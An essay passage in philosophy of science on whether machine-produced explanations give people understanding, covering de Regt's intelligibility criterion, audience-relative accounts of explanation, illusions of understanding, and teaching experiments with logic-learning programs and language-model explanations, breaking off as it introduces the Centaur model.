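Schutz let the commuter and her fellow drivers decide whether an account of her detour made sense. Some philosophers of science take a similar view of physics, where there is no human subject to consult. They think a theory's intelligibility depends on the scientists who work with it. If this also holds for theories of behaviour, a program could supply an intelligible account without understanding anything itself. It would also follow that investigators who could not use the account would understand the behaviour no better, however capable the program was.

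### What scientists can do with a theory

The philosopher Henk de Regt has worked this idea out in most detail, at first with Dennis Dieks. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), they proposed a general criterion of intelligibility and held that which theories meet it depends on context and can change over time. In the full version, set out in de Regt's later book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a theory T is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise "the qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". Under a second criterion, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself.

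The commuter's rule, to take the river road when her phone shows a delay of more than five minutes, easily meets the criterion. An investigator who has read it can see without arithmetic that she will detour more often when there is a football match near the bridge, less often if the bridge is widened, and that she will drive into the queue if her phone is flat. The rival theory, that she counts each minute of standing still as two minutes of driving, also meets the criterion, since anyone can see that roadworks on the river road would make her put up with longer queues. So the criterion doesn't help us choose between the two theories.

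Now suppose a large neural network, trained on the trips of a million drivers, predicts her route better than either theory. An investigator who wonders how a football match would affect her route has to encode the match as input and run the network, which means doing the exact calculation. The answer might be right every time without making the investigator any better at guessing the next one. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, compares such theories to a chess engine's moves, which grandmasters trust because the engine wins, even when they cannot say why it chose them. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a network may map observations directly to predictions without any explicit theory of what lies behind the observations, and successful prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding.

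The network could still become intelligible. *Technological Understanding* (2025) points out that de Regt denies that intelligibility is an intrinsic property of a theory and lets its standards vary between scientific communities. He requires only that scientists can use the theory in at least one of its representations. If researchers discovered that the network's output depended almost entirely on the delay and the weather, they could write a short rule that met this requirement. The rule would also have to be faithful to the network, which is hard to establish. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that such after-the-fact explanations can give scientists some grasp of how the model fits together, but not an understanding of why it behaves as it does.

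*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports that the philosopher Emily Sullivan doubts that opacity is the real obstacle. She blames "link uncertainty", the difficulty of establishing that an opaque model is valid for the world outside it. Meskhidze makes a related point about cosmologists, who gain understanding by using machine learning alongside simulations they already understand. A psychologist could likewise use the route-predicting network to find out which circumstances change people's routes without examining its inner workings, as long as independent evidence showed that drivers notice and respond to those circumstances.

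A more worrying problem is that de Regt's criteria have little to do with truth. A reviewer of his book objects that just-so stories, explanations made up to fit known facts, seem able to meet all of them. For example, someone might say that the commuter hates standing still because her distant ancestors were safer on the move. The story has obvious consequences, fits her log and contains no contradiction, but nobody has any reason to believe it. De Regt makes such stories harder to exclude by treating fit and consistency as values that scientists can rank differently from case to case. The reviewer notes that he allows psychology and sociology to rely on "loosely circumscribed theoretical principles" but rejects intelligent design because its principles yield no specific explanations that fit the facts. The reviewer does not find it obvious that the principles of psychology do much better.

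### The audience's questions and objections

For de Regt, the context consists largely of what scientists are skilled at. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had earlier made explanation depend on what they ask. Van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the same statement may or may not be an explanation depending on whether it answers one. He represents a why-question by three things:

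Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the fact in question. X is the contrast class, which contains P and the alternatives that did not happen. It makes explicit the "rather than" that everyday questions often leave out. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of consideration counts as an answer.

The relevance relation matters more for machine explanations. Two investigators could both ask why the commuter took the river road rather than the bridge, with the same P and X. If the first wants her reason, the queue is a good answer and the five-minute threshold is an odd one. If the second wants the steps she went through, the threshold is the better answer. A program that prints the threshold answers only the second investigator, and it may have no way to tell which one asked.

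But there must be some limit on what counts as relevant, and the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued that van Fraassen had no adequate way to set one. On his account, an astrologer who asks why someone took the river road, and wants to know where the planets were, could get a true and relevant answer that explains nothing. De Regt accepts a milder result of the same kind. Philosophers usually consider it a mistake to explain a flagpole's height by the length of its shadow, but he replies that in some contexts the shadow does explain the height.

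The philosopher Helen Longino's work suggests that criticism from other people keeps an audience from accepting whatever suits it. As Lee and Schunn explain, she attributes objectivity, in degrees, to communities and their procedures rather than to individuals. A community needs public places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and shared standards that critics can appeal to. Its members must respond to criticism with new data, new arguments or changed beliefs. They must also have roughly equal intellectual authority, with allowance for differences in ability and education.

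These conditions require reasoning to be shared among investigators. Suppose a psychologist publishes the five-minute threshold that a program found, and a colleague objects that the phone records are missing for a dozen evenings. The psychologist can redo the analysis or withdraw the claim without involving the program. The condition most at risk is equality of authority. If the colleague keeps quiet because the program has been right so often before, criticism will stop even though there is still a journal to publish it in.

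Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that objectivity in Longino's sense amounts to agreement about standards that themselves depend on context. Astrologers could hold conferences and answer one another's objections by standards they all share. They would do worse if they also had to answer astronomers, and Longino does want criticism from several points of view, but a claim that survives every available critic may still be false.

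### Machines as teachers and tools

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, applied de Regt's criterion to machines. They chose it because one can check whether it is met by looking at what scientists can do, without inspecting their methods. They also collected accounts from dozens of scientists who had gained new ideas with the help of computers, and sorted the computers' contributions into three roles.

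A computer can act as a microscope, showing people something that no experiment can yet reveal, such as how the sugars on the coronavirus spike protein behave as it opens and closes. It can also act as a muse, producing something surprising that people then make sense of. In one search for crystal structures at high pressure, the computer found that ammonia was stable as alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄, where chemists would have expected a dense arrangement of NH₃. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from acid-base chemistry, and they can now apply the idea to other materials without running a simulation. The arrangement of atoms that the computer found became an explanation when chemists connected it with a concept they already knew how to use.

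The third role is an agent, a machine that understands for itself. Krenn and colleagues had found no example by 2022, but they suggested a test for one. A human or a machine teaches a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions teacher and student separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher has understanding. A good textbook would fail because it cannot answer the referee, although its readers might do very well. The student's half of the test is the important one for someone who only wants to know whether a machine's account can explain things to people.

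Krenn and colleagues set aside whether the machine's explanation is true, and say that false theories may also give genuine understanding. This is perhaps acceptable in physics, where many useful models are known to be false in some respect, but it is more awkward in psychology. The referee would pass a teacher and a student who both fluently explained the commuter's behaviour in terms of a threshold, even if she in fact weighs the minutes.

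In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) later concede that the words "without performing exact calculations" are hard to apply to a machine, and that the teaching test, their way around this problem, does not work on a large scale. They had more success using de Regt's idea to design software. Krenn's group had programs that could design quantum experiments no physicist had managed to find, but understanding one design usually took weeks. Their algorithm Theseus, introduced in 2021, represents each design as a graph and removes any parts the design doesn't need. After it solved a problem about producing entanglement (a quantum link between particles), the researchers saw at once what made the solution work and extended it to more complex systems. Physicists can understand Theseus's solutions even if it doesn't think as they do, but the solutions must be in a form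 they can work with.

According to Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for their own ends, and deserve credit for acquiring those skills. A skill is more than an ability. Anyone with good eyesight can see the grey patches on an X-ray, but a radiologist has learned through deliberate practice to see a tumour.

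On this account, current AI systems understand nothing, because they are not responsible for what they can do. Stuart takes this from the majority view among philosophers of AI and acknowledges that it is contentious. De Regt disagrees. With Barman and other colleagues, he has proposed measuring understanding in both humans and machines by what they do, including how well they explain a phenomenon and how many correct what-if inferences they draw about it. Stuart replies that such a benchmark might detect only abilities.

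Stuart agrees that AI can increase the understanding of people who receive an explanation, so the dispute makes little difference to them. A laboratory that uses AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, gains some understanding of how proteins fold by combining the program's abilities with its members' skills and responsibility. The requirement of credit looks less useful here, because an investigator can grasp the commuter's threshold in ten seconds without deserving praise, and Stuart has to class such easy cases as a "deviant" kind of understanding. The requirement of skill is more helpful, since an investigator who has learned to tell when a machine-made rule is likely to fail understands more than one who only passes the rule on.

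### What a research community has to keep

Skills can also be lost, and one researcher's skill is not much use if nobody else can check the work. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (October 2026), Heidari and Mohseni take up both problems. They assume that AI already does the central work of science better than people do, with fewer mistakes, less bias and less effort, so that their argument will still hold as the systems improve. They then ask what people should still do themselves.

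Heidari and Mohseni propose a two-part test. Researchers may delegate a task to AI only if their community can still explain, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills for doing so. Accountable humans must also decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for people. Understanding, in their sense, covers comprehension, critical assessment and capability retention. With the commuter's threshold, comprehension would include knowing that the theory assumes she looked at her phone. Critical assessment would include thinking of the roadworks test and being willing to drop the theory if it failed. Capability retention means that psychologists could still find and test theories like this one without the program. Heidari and Mohseni think that heavy reliance on AI weakens assessment and capability sooner than comprehension. They cite an experiment in which people who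 learned a new programming library with AI assistance later understood it less well and were worse at debugging, without having saved much time.

They call a finding verified when accepted methods have confirmed it, and understood when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. Such a proof can be certain to be correct even if nobody understands why the theorem holds. The results count as verified but not yet understood until mathematicians can explain the key ideas, criticise them and extend the methods to new problems. People may use such findings in the meantime, just as doctors prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works, but papers should say whether any human can explain the result. Behavioural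 science would be in the same situation if a network forecast commuters' routes in one city after another and no psychologist could explain why it worked.

One objection is that scientists have always depended on experts whose work they could not follow. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in those cases some member of the community does understand the work, and others can question that person and hold them responsible. When no human understands an AI's output, the community has no such person. They mention Ortmann's rival view that people need only established reliability to rely on AI. They answer that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that understanding is an aim of science in its own right. The reply is convincing for the oracle-like network, but it does not count against a threshold that a program discovered and that any psychologist can explain and criticise, because people in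 the community do understand it.

Someone might also propose admitting AI systems to the scientific community, so that their understanding counts towards the community's. Heidari and Mohseni answer that even if AI systems were members, their understanding would not be human understanding, and science serves human ends only when humans themselves understand. They add that present systems do not answer to professional norms, cannot be punished as members can and have no reputation at stake. But they write that it would be hard to refuse membership to future systems that could take part in the practices by which scientists answer for their claims.

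The first half of that answer is close to true by definition, and it will not persuade a critic who thinks science aims at understanding, no matter who has it. Heidari and Mohseni argue more convincingly that an accurate AI might not stay accurate in a new domain and might not share people's aims. To check for these problems, people need a method that does not rely entirely on the system they are checking, so they need to understand something themselves. They admit this argument would weaken if someone found a way to align AI with human aims and could prove that it worked.

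### Whether a satisfied audience is a safe guide

De Regt, Stuart, and Heidari and Mohseni all define an audience's understanding by what its members can do. In experiments and everyday life, people are more often asked whether an explanation satisfies them, which is much easier to find out.

Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, looked at what makes an explanation of a self-driving car satisfying. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car slows at a corner where a building blocks the view, turns right and stops for pedestrians. In the first study, 54 people in the United States each watched seven animations and were told where the blue car was going. For half of them, the instructions called it a self-driving car. They then described what it did and answered three more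 questions in their own words:

| Type of explanation | What participants had to write |
|---|---|
| Purpose (teleological) | Why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal |
| Mechanism | How the scenario influenced the car to take these actions |
| Counterfactual | What changes to the scenario would make the car act differently |

In the second study, 382 other people rated the resulting 986 explanations, without the plain descriptions. Each rater saw one animation and 13 explanations of it, and each explanation received five to seven sets of ratings. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the scores for satisfaction, completeness and detail into a five-point measure of quality.

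Explanations written in response to the purpose and mechanism questions scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones, with estimated effects of 0.09 for purpose and 0.10 for mechanism. The raters also judged how far each explanation mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions. Whichever question the writer had answered, this predicted quality better than anything else they judged, including the number of causes and references to other traffic. An explanation that the car acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians" scored 4.8, while one that it just followed the directions scored 2.06. Whether the writer had been told that the car drove itself made no detectable difference.

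People seem quite willing to explain a machine by its purposes, as Dennett's intentional stance would suggest. It is less clear how much the ratings tell us about what makes an explanation good. The same raters judged both purpose and quality, so someone who liked an explanation may have been more inclined to see a purpose in it. Longer explanations also got higher ratings. People wrote all of the explanations, so the experiment does not show how readers respond to a machine's own account. The writers were explaining what they saw in an animation, not how a particular driving program worked, so a score of 4.8 could not mean that an explanation was faithful to such a program. Gyevnar and colleagues did not test whether the highly rated explanations helped anyone predict what the car would do next. They also warn that talk of what a car "wanted" could draw attention away from its designers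 after an accident.

Satisfaction and usefulness sometimes go together. In earlier experiments that Gyevnar and colleagues describe, people saw a simple program decide whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. They preferred counterfactual explanations, such as that the person would have been under the limit after three units, to explanations that cited the five units actually drunk. Research on such simple systems also found that counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions more. But the preference did not carry over to the more complicated task of driving, so people do not prefer counterfactual explanations in every setting.

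In other cases, people feel that they understand something but cannot explain it or predict what it will do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named one such case the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts, people feel that they know how a bicycle or a zip works until someone asks them to explain it in detail, and then their confidence collapses. Similarly, Chromik and colleagues found that users who were given explanations of an AI system felt that they understood it but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

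*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) offers a possible reason. Participants had to predict how a system would classify the sentiment of sentences. As noise increased, their predictions got worse, but they kept rating the system as equally predictable. The authors hypothesise that participants already had their own opinions about whether a sentence was positive, which gave them the illusion of understanding the system. If they are right, investigators of human behaviour should be especially careful, because they have opinions about nearly everything people do. An investigator who hates traffic jams may feel that the five-minute threshold must be true only because they are impatient themselves.

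Making an explanation clearer does not necessarily prevent misunderstanding. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews evidence that people can misinterpret highly comprehensible explanations, and that they generalise from an explanation of one decision to the whole system. A reader who learns why the commuter turned off on Tuesday could easily conclude that she always avoids the bridge.

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that scientists, too, are vulnerable to thinking they understand more than they do. People mistake other people's understanding for their own. In one experiment, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well said they understood it better themselves, although they had been given no explanation of it. A psychologist whose program predicts choices with 97 per cent accuracy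 could make a similar mistake. Messeri and Crockett describe a "prediction–explanation fallacy", in which scientists use a model built for prediction to explain a phenomenon, although even the most accurate model may have little to do with the process that generated the data.

They add two illusions that could affect a whole field. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that AI tools are good at testing. If psychologists came to rely on programs that search for rules about numbers, they might stop asking what a traffic jam means to the person sitting in it. In the illusion of objectivity, scientists believe that an AI tool has no standpoint or represents every standpoint, although it carries over those of its developers and its training data. Either illusion would weaken the safeguard that Longino relies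 on, since critics who all use the same tool are likely to miss the same things.

Messeri and Crockett do not expect better technology to solve this, because people would put even more trust in systems that are more capable and human-like. Their article is an argument from existing research, and many of the experiments they describe tested students or members of the public, not scientists at work. Scientists may be better than most people at noticing what they don't know, at least in their own specialities. Messeri and Crockett consider the risk lower when researchers use AI for tasks within their own expertise, and they suggest working in teams whose members differ in background and training.

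How much an explanation misleads people also depends on what they already know. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several ways of presenting a language model's answer to a problem, and measured how often people trusted the answer when it was wrong. People who could solve the problem themselves did best when they saw only the answer, while people who had no idea how to solve it did better with any of the explanations than with none. People who had some familiarity with the problem but were not confident of solving it made the most accurate judgments, and misplaced their trust least, when they saw points both for and against the answer. For this group, a summary of the model's reasoning was the worst of the explanations. Investigators with two rival theories of the same commuter are usually in this middle group, because they know a good deal about how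 people choose but not which theory is right. They would probably benefit from seeing the case against each theory as well as the case for it.

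## Teaching experiments with logic-learning programs

People can feel that they understand an explanation when they do not, so a better test is what they can do after seeing it. Researchers have run such tests in inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn explicit logical rules from examples. They check whether people who read a rule do better than people who only studied the examples.

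Logic-learning programs are an especially clear case of an explainer that does not reason as humans do. A logic learner has no model of other minds, so it cannot take its reader's point of view. It selects rules only by formal criteria, such as whether a rule fits the examples and how short it is. In the teaching experiments, it also could not respond to objections. If people still learn from its rules, then an explainer can teach people a rule without sharing their reasoning.

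### How a program learns a rule

A logic learner starts from background knowledge and two sets of examples, positive and negative. Suppose the background knowledge lists the fathers and mothers in one family, and includes the facts that Jake is Alice's father and Alice is Ted's mother. The researchers tell the program that the relation it has to learn holds between Jake and Ted but not between Jake and Alice. The program looks for a rule H that meets two conditions when combined with the background knowledge B:

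B ∪ H ⊨ e, for every positive example e

B ∪ H ⊭ e, for every negative example e

The sign ⊨ means "logically implies". The rule and the known facts together must imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

Many of these programs search by filling in templates. One template might be "X is related to Y if X stands in relation Q to some Z, and Z stands in relation R to Y". With "father" in both slots, the rule picks out fathers of fathers and misses Jake and Ted. The program can instead invent a new relation, which holds whenever one person is the father or the mother of another, and put that in both slots. In words, the resulting rule is:

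*X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some person Z, and Z is a parent of Y.*

The program itself prints arbitrary symbols for the relations it has defined. The words "parent" and "grandparent" come from whoever reads the rule.

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, researchers in 1992 used a logic-learning program to learn how the structure of a group of drug molecules affects their binding to an enzyme. Whether people can learn from the rules such a program produces is a separate question.

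### Michie's three grades of machine learning

The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988 that researchers should judge learning programs by what they can communicate as well as by how well they predict. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe his three grades, which also apply to a program that studies the commuter:

| Grade | What the program must do | The commuter |
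|---|---|---|
| Weak | Predict better as it gets more data | It forecasts her route better after 200 trips than after 50 |
| Strong | Also state what it has learned in symbols | It prints the five-minute rule |
| Ultra-strong | Also teach people, who then do better than people who studied only the data | Investigators who read the rule forecast her route better than investigators who read only the log |

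Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to show that a program had reached the highest grade. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody had a measure of comprehension, so they adapted one from the reading tests that schoolchildren take. A rule's comprehensibility for a group of people is the average accuracy with which they classify new cases after studying the rule briefly and without looking at it again. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, then defined the effect of an explanation as a difference:

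effect = (mean score after studying the machine's explanation) − (mean score after studying the examples alone)

The explanation is beneficial if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative.

Like de Regt's criterion, this measure depends on the audience. But it allows exact calculation, so a participant can get full marks by working through the rule step by step.

### A rule that students could use but not find

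Muggleton and colleagues tested 43 cognitive science undergraduates at the University of Osnabrück. They disguised the family tree as an invented chemistry, with two-letter codes in place of people's names and "exothermic" in place of "grandparent". A program called Metagol had learned the rule from a few positive and negative examples.

Twenty-two of the students had to find the rule from the same examples. Thirteen tried to write it down, and one succeeded. The other 21 in this group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After reading Metagol's rule, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test.

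Some of the improvement could have come from practice, since they had already taken one test. But another 21 students, who had done an unrelated task in the meantime, were shown the rule straight away and scored 4.33. This was not significantly different from 5.24 and far above what the first group had scored from the examples alone. Most students could use the program's rule, although nearly all had failed to find it themselves and the program had no information about what they would find difficult.

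However, all these students had a good background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language used for Metagol's rules. They could already read the rules, so the result provides little evidence about readers who would need a translation.

An earlier experiment with 78 students suggests that readers also contribute concepts they already have. Muggleton and colleagues showed the students rules for four family relations. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", and others saw meaningless symbols. The familiar words made the rules easier to understand. Students who could work out the right name for a relation also answered more questions correctly. For "ancestor", the hardest of the four, they scored 5.75 on average, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Muggleton and colleagues point out that answering the questions correctly could instead have helped students find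 the name. In a pilot study, though, some students wrote names next to the symbols before answering, without being told to. They seem to have connected an unfamiliar structure with a familiar concept, as the chemists did with the computer's ammonia crystal.

### When a correct rule makes people worse

A correct rule can leave people worse off than if they had never seen it. Ai and colleagues found this with MIPlain, a program that learned to win at noughts and crosses. They first taught the game itself to university students, German school pupils and online workers, and the explanations had no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the pupils seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information.

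The researchers therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories spread over three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The two games have exactly the same structure, but few people notice.

In the main comparison, 58 online workers with middling initial scores answered 15 questions about which move to make, practised on nine positions and then answered 15 more. Everyone saw the correct answers during practice. Half also saw text and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules, that explained why one move worked and another failed. The rules mention "pairs", which a player has when they hold two of the three territories needed to win and the third is still free.

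| Position | The rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a set of three | No detectable effect |
| Win in two moves | Move so that you have two pairs and your opponent has none | Better scores than self-taught players (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, let your opponent block it, then make two pairs | Scores fell (p = 0.005), although both groups had started level |

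Another 30 online workers also had to describe their strategies in writing. Those who had seen the explanations described the win-in-two strategy well in only 2 of 37 answers. In about half of the other 35 cases, they had still chosen the right move. These players could do more than they could explain, so testing their performance revealed ability that asking for explanations would have missed.

### The cognitive window

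Ai and colleagues explain the results with what they call a cognitive window. To help people, a rule must satisfy two limits, one on its length and one on the effort of applying it.

They assume that people learn a rule by searching through possible rules, much as the program does. If there are m templates and p basic relations, and each if-then statement has at most j conditions, the number of possible rules with n statements is:

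mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

For the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra statement multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. There are 1,024 possible rules with two statements, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven. Ai and colleagues estimated that the online workers could cope with two statements and a group of university students with four. The win-in-two rule has two statements, while the win-in-three rule has seven when written out in full. The researchers think the win-in-three rule did harm because people learned only part of it.

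To estimate effort, the researchers add up the symbols a person would have to process at each step. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, one for the board and one for each square, and finding a single legal move takes 34. A rule can help only if applying it takes less effort than solving the problem knowing only the legal moves and what counts as a win. Counting pairs is a useful short cut because the player no longer has to imagine the game through to the end. A player who can win in one move doesn't need a short cut and looks for the winning territory with or without an explanation. That would account for why explanations had no effect in that case.

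The window fits the results, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Ai and colleagues based the limits of two and four statements on what participants in the same experiment wrote about their strategies, and did not test these limits on new people. The longest rule also applied to the hardest positions, so it is difficult to separate the effect of rule length from that of difficulty. Only nine people in the student group had middling initial scores, and just two of those had learned without explanations.

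If something like the window exists, it affects explanations of behaviour too. Suppose the commuter follows a rule with seven parts, involving the weather, the day of the week and how late she left. Although this rule would be faithful, it could harm an investigator's forecasts. Someone who read the full rule and remembered half of it might predict her route worse than someone who had only looked through her log.

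Teaching a long rule in pieces may help people learn it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight using a balance. People did better if they learned to merge two sorted groups before learning to sort a whole collection. Explanations taken from a program's rules also helped them improve their sorting strategies. The researchers had chosen the order of the lessons.

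### Explanations written by language models

In the Island Game, people had adjusted the wording of the explanations by hand. This takes expert effort for every new subject, and a language model might do it instead. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) built a system to do this and tested it on active learning, the strategy of choosing the most informative example or test.

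Their participants had to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good test divides the suspects into two groups of equal size. If a test puts a fraction p of the suspects in the smaller group, the information it is expected to give, in bits, is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A test that splits eight suspects four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one suspect from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits.

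A logic learner first found rules for choosing the best test. Two language models trained on computer code put the rules into plain English, and a larger model combined their versions into one explanation. Three models then scored the results and rated these explanations above the hand-made ones from the earlier teaching experiments. The researchers read the top-scoring quarter and picked explanations that were technically correct.

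The researchers recruited 150 people online and analysed the results of 144. Forty taught themselves, 62 read the language models' explanations and 42 read short explanations written by experts. All practised on circuits and were then tested on circuits, on water pipes with a blockage and on finding a number in an ordered list. The best strategy in all three cases is to divide the possibilities in half. The researchers scored each choice by how much information it would give compared with the best choice available.

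The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the tasks (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists). The researchers then ran an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done best on their first question. Among them, readers of the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than the other two groups. Readers of the language models' explanations did no better than people who had taught themselves. The subgroup was small, however. Both groups of readers also saw highlighted diagrams that the self-taught group did not, so the experts' wording may not explain all of their readers' advantage over that group.

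The experts explained how to choose a test in three sentences, which come down to comparing the two groups that each test would produce and picking the test whose smaller group is largest. The language models' explanation introduced four named tools, such as a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator", before giving five steps and a list of reasons. The judging models had rewarded depth and detail, and Ai and colleagues suspect that the length made the explanation harder to use than the task required.

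The judges were also unreliable about correctness. They gave 8, 6 and 9 points to one explanation that the researchers rejected. Its method was to count the gates before and after each test point, which does not work for circuits in general.

The models that wrote the explanations date from early 2025 or before, so later ones might do better. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that an explanation will teach well because it reads like a good teacher's. The language models wrote fluently for a non-technical reader, but whatever social abilities they had, their explanations gave people no measurable help. By contrast, Metagol's bare rules had helped students who could read Prolog.

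### Confirming, refuting and learning from an explanation

In these experiments the machine explains and the person listens. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, look for signs of intelligibility in an exchange between the two. They propose three axioms for explanations that a machine gives a person:

- **Confirmation:** if the person ratifies the explanation, it is intelligible to them.
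- **Refutation:** if the person refutes the explanation, it is intelligible to them.
- **Performance:** if the explanation improves the person's performance, it is intelligible to them.

Three matching axioms cover explanations that a person gives a machine. Each axiom states a sufficient condition, so an explanation may be intelligible even if none applies.

People often show that they have understood something by saying what is wrong with it, which makes the refutation axiom less odd than it may seem. Baskar and colleagues describe a program that decided whether chest X-rays showed Covid-19 and gave its reasons. In one case it ruled out the disease, and a senior radiologist objected that its explanation had left out a cloudy area in the upper right lung. The radiologist could hardly have made this objection without following the explanation.

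But someone may also refuse to accept a mathematical proof because they cannot follow it. Baskar and colleagues therefore add a stricter protocol. Someone who agrees with both the prediction and the explanation ratifies them. Someone who disagrees with one of the two either refutes the message or revises their own view, and someone who disagrees with both rejects it. The exchange counts as intelligible for that person only if they ratify or revise at least once and never reject. It is two-way intelligible if the machine also meets this condition.

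The radiologist judged the program's explanations for 30 X-rays, ratifying 17, refuting 11 and rejecting two. Under the axioms, the 28 explanations that were ratified or refuted would count as intelligible, but under the protocol only the 17 ratified ones do. The protocol is probably too strict here, since the radiologist gave reasons for the 11 refutations.

An older program called PEIRS learned through this kind of exchange. It interpreted laboratory results for a pathologist and displayed the rules behind each conclusion. When the pathologist disagreed and supplied a correction, the program changed its rules accordingly. Over about 120 working days, a pathologist with no programming skills expanded it from about 200 rules to 950. By then, both its conclusions and its reasons for them were correct in about 92 per cent of cases.

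Answering challenges is one of the three components of shared reasoning, and PEIRS could do this in a limited way without any model of the pathologist's mind. But it accepted every correction, so it could not save the pathologist from a mistake by objecting, as a colleague might have.

In *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024) tried the protocol with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two chemists each discussed with it how to make 20 drug molecules. By the protocol's definition, 19 of the first chemist's sessions and 17 of the second's were two-way intelligible. A session is "ultra-strong" for a participant who revises their view at least once and otherwise only agrees. No session was ultra-strong for either chemist, but 8 of the first chemist's sessions and 11 of the second's were ultra-strong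 for the model.

Agreement in such an exchange is not evidence that either party is right. To connect their protocol to the performance axiom, Baskar and colleagues assume that a person who adopts the machine's view has improved, which is false whenever the machine is wrong. In Mestha and colleagues' sessions with the two chemists, the same problem applied to the model. It could revise its answers in response to a chemist without performing any better, and nothing checked whether its revisions made it more accurate. The performance axiom gives stronger grounds when researchers measure performance against something outside the conversation, as they did in the teaching experiments.

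### From concepts to behaviour

Participants in the three main teaching experiments learned what a grandparent is, how to win a game or how to find a fault, but not why someone acted as they did. The researchers knew the right answers in advance, because the definition of a grandparent determines who is one and the rules of the Island Game determine which moves win. Nobody has a comparable way to check an explanation of the commuter's reasoning, so the experiments are limited in what they can show about explanations of behaviour.

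One could still run Michie's test on the commuter. One group of investigators would study her log, and a second would study both the log and the five-minute rule. Each group would then predict her route on new evenings with known delays. The rule would pass if the second group predicted better. But a third group that read the rival theory, that she weighs up the minutes, would do as well as the second until the roadworks began, so a pass would not show that the rule is faithful.

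People's behaviour is also less consistent than the relations in a family tree. The logical conditions require a rule to fit every example, and the Island Game experiment assumed data without errors. To fit all 200 of the commuter's evenings, a rule would need extra conditions for the night she was tired and missed her turn. Unless the program could tolerate some exceptions, its rule might soon become too long for anyone to use.

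Adopting a rule also differs from attributing it to someone else. A player who learns to make two pairs has a good reason for a move and can see that it works by winning. The commuter's rule, however, gives an investigator a claim about another person, which may be false even if following the rule would be a sensible way to drive home.

Ai and colleagues came closest to explaining behaviour in a small demonstration at the end of their paper. One participant in the Island Game could have won at once by taking the last territory on one island, but moved to another island instead. From this single move, Metagol learned a rule that explains the move as an attempt to stop his opponent from taking all of the other island, which makes the mistake understandable. Ai and colleagues hope programs could one day use such rules to work out what a learner has misunderstood and correct it.

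However, one move is very little evidence. The player may have overlooked the win without meaning to block anyone. A position with an immediate win and nothing to block would help decide between these explanations. If he was blocking, he should take the win, but if he tends to overlook wins, he may well miss this one too.

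## Centaur and the dispute over prediction as explanation

The rules in the teaching experiments were short enough for a person to read. Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments, outputs a probability for each option a participant could choose, but no rule. Its predictions are usually better than those of the models psychologists wrote for the purpose. Psychologists disagree about whether this helps explain the choices.

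### From Llama to Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-source language model from Meta. They then compiled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and transcribed each experiment into plain English by hand. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and its result. In one gardening task, for example, a participant sees a tree with many leaves and few branches, presses a key to reject it, and learns that planting it would have earned 50 points.

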